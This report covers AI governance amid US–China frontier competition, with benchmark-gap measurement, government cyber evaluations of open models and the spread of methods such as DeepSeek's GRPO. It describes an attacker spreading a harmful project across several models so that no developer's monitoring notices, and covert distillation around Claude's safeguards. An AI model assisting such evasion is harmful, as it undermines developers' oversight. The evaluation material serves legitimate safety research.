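# Governing AI when several countries have frontier developers

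## What it means to have several AI frontiers

The frontier of artificial intelligence is the highest level of capability that any model has reached at a given time. The term can also refer to the highest level within one country or one class of models, such as those that anyone may download. A frontier developer is an organisation that trains models at or near the frontier. As of December 2026, nearly all frontier developers are companies in the United States and China. They work under different laws, compete for some of the same customers and learn from one another's results. A government that wants these systems to be safe therefore has to deal with companies it cannot command.

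### Basic terms

Developers train a model with software that works through a huge body of text, code and images, repeatedly adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights or parameters, to improve its outputs. Training takes a great deal of processing power, or compute, most of which comes from specialised chips. Large 4, a model the French company Mistral released in October 2026, has about 1.05 trillion parameters. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) reports that Mistral trained it on 3,800 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres. That is a modest amount of hardware by frontier standards. The run lasted about two months, according to 商傳媒's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026).

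Mistral published the weights of Large 4, making it an open-weight model that anyone with enough hardware can download, run and modify. Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, is a closed-weight model. Anthropic keeps the weights private and sells access through its own and licensed services. The difference affects safeguards, which are measures such as trained refusals, monitoring and account bans that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Anthropic can monitor Claude for suspicious use and close accounts, but Mistral cannot do this for copies of Large 4 on other people's servers, and it cannot recall those copies.

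### Three meanings of "several frontiers"

"Several AI frontiers" sometimes means that rival developers are at the same level. This is clearly true within the United States, where *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Parity between American and Chinese developers is rarer, but it does occur on individual tests. The testing company Artificial Analysis uses head-to-head comparisons to score models on the quality of finished work products. On its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 has 1,866 points, Meta's Muse Wonder has 1,857, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, has 1,856. Each score has a margin of error of about 26 points, so the test cannot separate the three models.

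Broader measures show China trailing the United States. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis' general index in July 2026 but had fallen to ninth by mid-September, behind newer American models, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). By 8 December no Chinese model was left in the top ten, the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 reported in *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). The size of the gap depends heavily on how it is measured. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the state-owned China Daily, put the difference in performance at a record low of around 3 percent. Seven weeks later, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a possible lag of up to nine months, where the lag is the time between one model's release and the release of a later rival that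 performs about as well.

Alternatively, the developers may lead in different areas. Kyle Chan, a China scholar at the Brookings Institution, made this case in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* and, at length, to a US House committee in April 2026. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told the committee that Chinese policymakers mainly want AI to work as a general-purpose technology across the economy, rather than to reach artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined term for AI that matches people across all kinds of tasks. Chinese companies therefore put more of their effort into efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines, partly by choice and partly because they lack chips and capital. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

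Each of these leads needs checking separately, and some are shakier than the general argument suggests.

Chinese developers save compute with designs that activate only part of a model for each piece of text, and with number formats that store weights less precisely. In July this seemed to give them a cost advantage over some rivals. Artificial Analysis (2026) put Kimi K3 at $0.94 per test task, against $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. By December, 虎嗅网 reported, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's index at $1.01 per task, while GLM-5.4 from the Chinese company Z.ai scored 42 at $5.08. The comparison is loose because Kimi K3 and GLM-5.4 come from different companies, but the cost advantage seen in July was hard to find by December.

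There is stronger evidence for China's lead in open weights. In late April, the three best open-weight models were all Chinese, and the top two scored six points below the best closed model, according to *Recent open weights model launches* (Artificial Analysis, 2026). *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that developers had by then built more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. But openness is a business decision that companies can reverse. As of late October, Moonshot had not published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (Le Fil IA, 2026), an AI-written summary of a French trade article.

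China's advantage in physical AI is manufacturing. The robot maker Unitree said it built over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and Chan thinks American firms may struggle to match that production. But Chan notes that Tesla and Google's Waymo lead in self-driving technology, and that some of the best models for controlling robots are American.

A JPMorganChase research paper describes the American and Chinese strategies as "different theories of how AI competition is won", with the United States betting on frontier capability and China on adoption and scale. This distinction is a little too simple for companies, since China's DeepSeek and Alibaba also talk about general intelligence. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* questions whether one company's technical edge translates into a national interest at all. The contributor sees the most genuine contest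 between the two states in military uses, most of which neither side has yet realised.

### The main developers in December 2026

A handful of American companies can build frontier models, while dozens of Chinese companies produce competitive ones. Gul points out that several of the Chinese models came from unlikely places, including a hedge fund and a food-delivery business. The index scores below are the December figures that 虎嗅网 reported, and most of the company histories come from Gul.

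| Developer | Country | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Claude Fable 5.2 heads the index with 65 points |
| OpenAI | US | GPT-6.2 Sol scores 57 at about a dollar a task; OpenAI also publishes some open-weight models |
| Google | US | The only other company in the top ten; publishes the open-weight Gemma series beside its closed models |
| Meta | US | Muse Wonder nearly tied for first place on the work-product test |
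| xAI (SpaceXAI) | US | Had a model ahead of Kimi K3 in September |
| Amazon, Nvidia | US | Build models beside their main businesses; Nvidia's Nemotron family is open-weight |
| MiniMax | China | M4 is the highest-ranked Chinese model, twelfth with 47 points |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3 reached third place worldwide in July |
| Z.ai | China | Spun out of Tsinghua University; GLM-5.4 scores 42 |
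| DeepSeek | China | Began as a hedge fund's side project; its R1 model shook stock markets in early 2025 |
| Alibaba | China | Its Qwen models are the base for the largest family of derivatives |
| ByteDance | China | Owner of TikTok; its Seedance is among the most capable video generators |
| Xiaomi | China | Within a year its MiMo models drew almost a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models |
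| Meituan | China | Food-delivery company; trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips |
| Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, iFlytek, SenseTime, StepFun, Baichuan | China | Each maintains its own family of models |

### Is anyone else near the frontier?

No developer outside the United States and China is at the frontier of general capability, and Mistral is the best candidate. When it previewed Large 4 in October, Mistral said the model significantly outperformed any open-weight model from the United States or Europe. Independent tests did rank it as the best model from outside the United States and China, but Downing (2026), in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, reported that it trailed open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. Its score of 38 placed it 64th among 225 models, 商傳媒 reported.

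Three weeks later the score of Mistral's preview fell to 25, because Artificial Analysis changed the test. In the new version of the index, 60 percent of the evaluations are private or have secret answers. Twelve models with published or promised weights lost between 12 and 16 points, while Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58, according to Le Fil IA. The open models may have lost points partly because they had been tuned to public questions. But the new version also gives more than half its weight to complex tasks that a model must carry out over many steps, so the drop could equally reflect a real weakness that the old test missed. The change left Mistral's preview 33 points behind Claude Opus 5.5, a leading American model, though it did better in narrower fields, especially cybersecurity.

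South Korea is a solid third in AI, according to an August assessment in mt.co.kr's *A "Dokpa-mo" Effect?* (2026). Its government is funding a contest to build a national model. In August it cut the field to teams under LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage, dropping the startup Motif despite strong benchmark results (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). A separate frontier programme with 4.7 trillion won does not start until March 2027 (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). Since the government is planning this second programme to reach the frontier, it presumably does not expect the contest to get it there.

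The remaining developers mostly compete by offering independence from foreign suppliers. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) lists Canada's Cohere, which sells systems that companies run in-house and has struck a deal with Germany's Aleph Alpha; South Korea's Naver, whose HyperCLOVA X serves the Korean market; and the United Arab Emirates' Falcon models, built first around Arabic. Nolan's *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (2026) describes Mistral making the same pitch to businesses that worry about losing access to closed AI. For such buyers, a model well behind the best can be worth having if nobody abroad can switch it off.

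### Three pictures of the future

Nobody knows whether this arrangement will last. Much of the disagreement is about how easily capability spreads, and three scenarios for the future differ on this.

In one scenario, a small group of American companies pulls ahead and stays there. This requires that copying become harder, that a lead in compute reinforce itself, and that rivals' talent fail to make up the difference. Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model shows how copying could become harder. In April 2026 the company announced that Mythos was too great a cybersecurity danger to release publicly, and gave access only to selected organisations. A contributor to ChinaFile argues that Chinese developers depend on Silicon Valley for their sense of what to build and, to some degree, for models to learn from, and that they cannot legally reach a model like Mythos. 虎嗅网 cites an estimate that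 a leading American developer has over 36 times as much compute as DeepSeek. It also reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development led by Claude rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent. If AI does more of the research, chips can partly replace researchers, and the company with more chips improves faster.

A second picture has two blocs, each with its own chips, models and customers. Copying works well within a bloc but poorly between them, and each side can make enough chips and train enough researchers for itself. During Donald Trump's first term, Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence* warned of separate technological spheres, with Europe, the Americas and Australia largely on American technology and Asia, Africa and the Middle East on Chinese. The chip market has moved some way in this direction. Nvidia held 90 percent or more of the Chinese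 AI chip market before 2023; by 2025 Chinese suppliers had nearly 41 percent, Chan told Congress. Models have not separated in the same way. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen, and Silicon Valley startups increasingly build on Chinese open models.

The third picture is of many developers in many countries. It assumes that methods spread through papers, published weights and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model) faster than anyone can contain them, that a large company can afford enough compute to get close to the frontier, and that able researchers are plentiful. Meituan is weak evidence for this picture. It entered the field in June 2026 and was in OpenRouter's top three by the end of the month, but OpenRouter measures how much customers use a model, and a cheap model can be popular without being near the frontier. Mistral's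 result is stronger evidence against the picture, because the company had money, skilled staff and thousands of Nvidia chips but only reached the middle of the field. Chan argues that distillation can improve a model only so far and does not fully explain Chinese progress, much of which rests on original research.

Several developments would help show whether to expect one lasting leader, two blocs or many developers. If American companies keep their best models private and the followers quickly fall further behind, then the followers were relying on those models, and a lasting leader becomes more likely. If the gap stays the same, the followers were relying on their own research. A model near the top of the rankings that was trained and run without American chips would make two blocs more likely, especially if third countries began to buy the chips along with the model. Many developers would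 become more likely if a growing number of companies, including some outside the two big countries, came within a fixed distance of the best model, or if researchers left the leading companies to start rivals abroad.

The latest figures suggest that the American lead may last. On the new version of the index, the best American score rose by seven points in little more than a month, while the best Chinese score rose by one, widening the gap from 12 points to 18. But that is a short period, and it included a burst of American releases. In July a single Chinese release had been enough to reach third place.

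### The problem for governments

A government can make rules for companies on its territory, goods its companies export and products sold in its market. None of these powers gives Washington authority over how Z.ai trains a model in Beijing, or gives Beijing authority over Google. But each country's rules affect the other's developers indirectly. American limits on chip exports slowed Chinese laboratories and, in Chan's account, pushed them towards efficient designs and domestic hardware. Legal pressure can also affect foreign developers, as when ByteDance paused the worldwide launch of Seedance after Hollywood studios threatened to sue.

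Gaps between countries' rules are also dangerous. Chan describes how a capable attacker could split a harmful project into requests to several American and Chinese models, so that no single company sees enough to be suspicious. Stricter monitoring by one country's developers would not stop this, and might lead the attacker to send more of the requests to the other country's models.

In December 2026, American companies hold all ten of the top places, so strictly speaking one government can regulate the frontier. But a dangerous capability is still dangerous when a company under another government acquires it a few months later, perhaps publishing the weights. An American rule that binds only American companies therefore covers each new capability only for roughly the months it takes companies elsewhere to catch up.

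## Measuring how far apart the frontiers are

Evaluators can measure how long followers take to catch up, though only roughly. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Choose tasks that an expert or a computer can mark.
2. Get the best performance out of each model, which testers call elicitation. This covers the instructions a model receives, the software tools it can use, how many attempts it gets and how many tokens it may spend. Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, and developers charge by them.
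3. Score every model on the same tasks.
4. Find the earlier rival model that scores about the same as the newer one.
5. Count the months between the two releases.

Each step in measuring the gap leaves room for judgement. In 2026, evaluators placed the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro between two and eight months behind the American frontier, depending on the evaluator and the tests used.

### The British study of hacking skills

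In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's body for testing advanced models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first comparison of open and closed models' cyber skills. The open models' lag matters because it gives defenders time to prepare before similar skills become available without safeguards. UK AISI tested two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, against closed American ones.

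The main test had 70 narrow tasks, each built around a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out how software functions without its source code. The tasks had four difficulty levels: 18 suited a technical person with little security experience, 25 suited someone with one to three years in the field, 19 suited someone with three to ten years, and eight suited an expert with more than ten. Every model had five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well at all four levels as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier, in February. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about level with Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

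UK AISI also ran the models through a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing at about the same point as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4 Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and below the frontier in hacking.

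From these results UK AISI concluded that open models trail by four to seven months. The figure fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose lag on the simulated network must be longer than seven months. UK AISI gives the network test less weight, partly because it has only a few such networks and partly because a model that stalls may lack the skill for the next step or be unable to sustain a long plan. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, favours the general explanation that open models can look strong and still apply their skills to new situations less well than closed ones. The data are not enough to show whether this explanation is right, and Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models.

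In UK AISI's internal tests, open models released between January and September 2025 trailed closed models by six to ten months. An open model of June 2026 matched closed models of February, so the gap in hacking skills seems to have narrowed. But that past lag does not show how long open models will need to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which in April 2026 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had ever recorded. UK AISI warns against assuming that open models will repeat those jumps on the same schedule.

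### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. A week later, the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gave a partial answer in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They tested the model on the same simulated network and added ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets towards writing working code to exploit each of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser. A full exploit lets an attacker take over the target. The table gives the agencies' results, with exact ExploitBench scores from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

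| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Full exploits, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached on the simulated network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

On average, K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2, the previous month's best open-weight model at hacking, and clearly worse than the leading American models. K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. With so few attempts, K3's true success rate could be anywhere from below 1 percent to about 45 percent. But the one success was enough for UK AISI and CAISI to conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because it had no active defenders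 and no penalty for setting off alarms.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of task. To see the American models' full ability, the testers had switched off their system-level safeguards, which are on in the public versions. The table therefore overstates the advantage an ordinary user would get from choosing an American model for an attack.

K3's hacking results were much weaker than its general scores. The Decoder suggests that covert distillation could be a reason, since Claude's safeguards would have kept advanced hacking answers out of any training data Moonshot took from it.

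### What 400 points means

CAISI combines results from many benchmarks on a single scale, borrowing a method from school examinations called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Every model has an ability, θ, and every task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

This is easier to read as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds are e^(θ − δ), so when two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities. CAISI scales ability so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, and a lead of D points multiplies the odds by 10^(D/400).

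If one model is 200 points ahead of another, its odds of solving a task are 10^(1/2), or about 3.2, times the weaker model's. When the weaker model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so the stronger model's odds are 3.2 to 1, a success rate of about 76 percent. When the weaker model solves a task 90 percent of the time, the same 200 points raise the rate only to about 97 percent, so easy tests make the models look closer than they are.

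CAISI used the scale in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026. The evaluation gave equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each plus or minus 28. A difference of 460 points means about 14 times the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent of the tasks on which DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance. The two models were nearly equal in competition mathematics, where DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 percent on each of three tests and GPT-5.5 scored 96 to 100. On a private test of translating programs between programming languages, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

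CAISI converted points into months by fitting one trend line to the best American models and another to the best Chinese ones. It found that the Chinese line was about eight months behind. The closest match to DeepSeek V4 Pro was OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025.

The scale describes a model's ability with a single number, which often isn't enough. In an earlier evaluation, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, scored 93 percent on one mathematics competition, compared with 92 for GPT-5, but 40 percent on one of the hacking benchmarks, compared with 74 for GPT-5. How far behind it was overall depends on how much weight mathematics and hacking get. The problem is worse for K3, because its position on CAISI's hacking scale is based on ExploitBench alone. CAISI therefore gave it a wider margin of error than other models.

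### Cost per task

A follower can also compete by doing the same work for less money. In the British study, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On narrow tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. On those that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but UK AISI ran the open models through other suppliers, so its actual costs may have differed.

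A user could make about 70 runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro for the price of one Opus run. A test that gives every model the same number of tokens doesn't account for this price difference. Cheap repeated runs help a model that succeeds occasionally, as K3 did on the network, but not one that always stalls at the same step.

DeepSeek's cost advantage looks much smaller beside a cheap American model. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, which had similar ability, scoring 749 on CAISI's scale. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 percent less to 41 percent more. DeepSeek charged more than twice as much as OpenAI for new input but less for output and stored input, so which model was cheaper depended on the task and could not be predicted from advertised prices alone.

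Price comparisons also become outdated quickly. K3 seemed to have a cost advantage in July, but it had largely disappeared by December, when OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra outscored every Chinese model at $0.96 a task, 虎嗅网 reported.

### Broader measures

Hacking is only one field, and most estimates of the overall gap come from indexes that combine many benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones between January and late May 2026. For each day of that period, it took the best open model then available and looked for the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better.

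The estimated lag depends on how "not significantly" is defined. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated its index many times from random samples of the data, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. This rule gives a lag of four months. Requiring the open model's best estimate to be higher increases the lag to six months. The lag can also be estimated from the gap in scores, which averaged eight index points. According to a separate analysis by Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, so eight points are worth about seven months of progress.

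The gap is hard to measure because developers release models in jumps, so a follower's model rarely matches one of the leader's exactly. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 lists three ways to handle this: compare the follower's model with the leader's next model above it, compare it with the next one below it, or draw smooth lines through both sets of scores. The first two overstate or understate the gap, and scaling01 prefers the third, which CAISI also uses.

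Comparing American and Chinese models gives similar results to comparing closed and open ones, because the best open models are mostly Chinese. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The two gaps could diverge if Chinese companies kept more of their best models closed.

Percentages are the least useful measure. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* relies partly on Arena, a website where people see two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 led with 1,503 points, and ByteDance's best model had 1,464. The Next Web (2026) described this as a collapse of the American lead to 2.7 percent, from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points on major benchmarks in 2023, but those figures are in different units. Arena's points work like chess ratings, whose zero is arbitrary,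 so adding 1,000 points to every model would cut the gap to 1.6 percent without changing anything about the models. On the standard chess formula, a 39-point lead means voters prefer the American model about 56 times in 100. That lead is small, but it measures popularity with voters, who may not notice the difference between a good answer and an excellent one on a hard problem.

Estimates diverged most after K3's release. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that the gap had shrunk to "something approaching a matter of weeks", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* put it at three to five months, down from six to nine months. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence had already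 measured a record-low gap of 6 percent for June, down from 9 percent in May. The government hacking tests alone did not suggest a gap of only a few weeks.

The newest figures, however, show a widening gap between the best American and the best Chinese model. 虎嗅网 reported that it grew from four points in January to 18 in December on Artificial Analysis's index. A new version of the index released in October accounts for part of the increase, but not for the last six points, which came after the release.

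An 18-point gap is hard to convert into months. At the pace of the latest American releases, it would equal only about three months of progress, but that pace was unusually fast, so the true lag is probably longer. In November, Ahmed reported an estimate of up to nine months, which is more in line with earlier measurements. For the first half of 2026, most independent tests support a lag of four to eight months. By December, the lag was probably at the upper end of that range or beyond.

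### How measurement goes wrong

Testing a model with a poor setup can make it look less capable than it is. Models do better with good scaffolding, the software that lets them use tools and divide a job into steps. In late 2024, the best scaffolding raised the average success rate on a software engineering benchmark by almost 40 percent, according to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. If an evaluator tunes the setup for one company's models and uses a basic one for another's, the difference in setup causes part of the measured gap. UK AISI did not optimise its setup for the open models in its July study, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

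Hosting can also lower a model's score. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside suppliers, whose versions sometimes contain faults. CAISI guarded against this by running DeepSeek V4 Pro on chips it rented itself and checking that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published results.

A low token limit can also stop a model that would have reached the answer slowly, and it lowers scores most on long tasks. CAISI allowed only 500,000 weighted tokens on one well-known software benchmark, and says this is likely one reason its scores there tend to be lower than other testers'. UK AISI checked its own result by raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens and using all 96 of its tasks. Each open model still matched the same closed models, so the limit probably did not cause the four-month lag.

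A lead on one benchmark can also be mistaken for a lead in AI overall. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) opened with Moonshot's K3 beating Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's test of front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. That was a real achievement, but Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* points out that K3 generally came behind Fable 5 on Moonshot's own benchmarks.

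The largest known distortion comes from developers who train their models for the tests. DeepSeek's published benchmarks put DeepSeek V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI's tests, some of them private, put it eight months behind, and CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks before seeing any results. DeepSeek may have reported only the tests on which its model did best, which could explain the difference without any training for the tests.

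*How far behind are open models*, by Håvard Tveit Ihle's team, provides broader evidence. The team, which runs a private coding benchmark called WeirdML, took 17 benchmarks and marked a series of scores on each, usually every 5 percent. It then measured the time between the first closed model passing each mark and the first open model passing it. OpenAI's o1-preview, for example, passed several marks in September 2024 that DeepSeek's R1 passed in January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months. The current gap was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. The team suspects that open developers either trained towards the public tests or failed to remove the questions from their training data. Faulty hosting of open models could also explain some of the difference, because testers are more likely to use outside suppliers when their questions are secret.

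The gap had been growing since January 2025 in both sets of benchmarks, whereas UK AISI found a narrowing gap in hacking. Both findings could be right, since they cover different skills, but UK AISI's result is therefore poor evidence of a general trend.

Finally, evaluators usually compare models that the public can use. Epoch AI notes that leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models, so its estimate may understate the true gap. If an American company keeps a model private for four months before releasing it, and a Chinese company finishes and releases an equally good one two months later, the measured lag is two months but the real one is six. A company can therefore shorten the measured lag by delaying a release, without slowing its research. Governments that want to know how much time they have would need to count from the day a developer first has a capability,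 which requires access to models before release.

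## How developers learn from one another openly

Followers catch up within months partly because developers give away much of what they know. Lawful learning runs through five main channels.

| Channel | What it carries | How fast | Who can close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and technical reports | An idea, sometimes a full recipe | Weeks or months to reproduce | The developer, before publication |
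| Downloadable weights and code | A finished capability | Hours or days | The developer, but only for future versions |
| Researchers who change employer or country | Unwritten know-how | Months | Employers in part; governments, through visas and investigations |
| Shared benchmarks | A target and a measure of progress | At once | Whoever writes the test, by keeping the questions secret |
| Knowing that something can be done | A reason to spend money on it | At once | Nobody, once the product is public |

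Model weights spread faster than anything else developers share openly. Meituan published the weights of LongCat-2.5 in November 2026, a week after introducing the model, according to Franzen's *Meituan releases the open weights of its LongCat-2.5 LLM with vision* (2026). The licence lets anyone use, change and resell them. But weights don't reveal how their developer produced them, so a company that can run and adapt LongCat-2.5 still needs a paper, or someone who did the work, to learn how to train its successor.

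Researchers who change employers take with them knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the paper on DeepSeek's best-known reasoning model, marks several authors who have since left the company. One of them, Luo Fuli, joined Xiaomi's MiMo team, though outsiders can't tell how much of MiMo's later success came from the move. Governments can discourage such moves between countries. From 2018 to 2022, the US government's China Initiative, a programme against foreign interference and theft, investigated Chinese researchers working in America. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) describes the programme as heavily criticised.

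Benchmarks let rival developers compare their models without contacting each other. DeepSeek tested R1 on SimpleQA and SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI had published, and on Chinese tests such as C-Eval. Artificial Analysis's index has switched to mostly private tests. Developers can still see where they rank, but they can no longer practise on the private questions.

Sometimes the most useful thing a developer can learn from a rival is that an approach works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and said it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason at length before answering, but kept the details secret. About four months later, DeepSeek's R1 reached several of the same benchmark scores. It is unclear how much OpenAI's announcement helped, because DeepSeek had published its own reinforcement learning algorithm earlier in 2024.

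### The DeepSeek R1 method

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a reward, and adjusts its weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. Developers had usually begun by training models on worked solutions. Guo and colleagues suspected that human solutions limited what a model could discover, so for an experimental version called R1-Zero they skipped this stage and rewarded only the result. The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), works in four steps:

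1. The model writes 16 answers to the same question.
2. A program rewards each answer for a correct result and for putting the reasoning between the required markers. It can compare a mathematical result with the known solution, or run code against tests.
3. The program compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group.
4. Training makes the better-than-average answers more likely and the others less likely.

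The comparison in the third step produces a number called the advantage. For answer i with reward rᵢ, it is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct and get a reward of 1, while the other 12 get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are properly formatted, the format reward adds the same amount to each and cancels out. The model learns nothing from a question it always or never solves, because every answer gets the same reward.

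The full objective also keeps each update small. Let ρᵢ be the probability of answer i under the updated model divided by its probability under the old one. Training maximises the average over the group of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD.

The clip limits how much the model can gain from changing an answer's probability in one update. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for drifting. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy every 400 steps.

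Much of GRPO came from PPO, an algorithm that OpenAI researchers published in 2017. PPO usually needs a second model, about as large as the first, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead uses the average reward for a group of answers. This saves memory and computation, which helps a company short of chips.

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps on 32 questions at a time, producing about 5.3 million answers in total. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, and taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7 percent. Its answers also grew longer and included more checking, although nobody had shown it how to do this. But they were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek therefore started with a few thousand readable examples and then applied reinforcement learning. It next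 trained the model on about 800,000 selected samples and ran a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. R1 scored 79.8 percent on the same competition.

### How others reproduced it

DeepSeek published the algorithm, the reward rules and the weights of R1, R1-Zero and several smaller models, but not the training data. By May 2025 it had not released the training configurations either, according to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to replicate the model. The current version of DeepSeek's paper gives many of those settings.

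Some teams took a shortcut called distillation. They had R1 write solutions to thousands of problems, usually discarded the wrong ones, and trained a smaller model on the rest. They did this openly, with a model its developer had published. The projects below all started from 32-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

| Project | Training examples | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own small model | 800,000 | 72.6% |
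| AM | 1.4 million | 72.7% |
| Light-R1 | 79,000 | 73.0% |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 68.0% |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 63.3% |
| s1K-1.1 | 1,000 | 56.7% |

Light-R1 matched DeepSeek's small model with a tenth of the data, and even 1,000 carefully chosen examples helped a lot. Of the outside projects' results, Light-R1's is also the most trustworthy, because only its technical report described properly removing benchmark questions from the training data.

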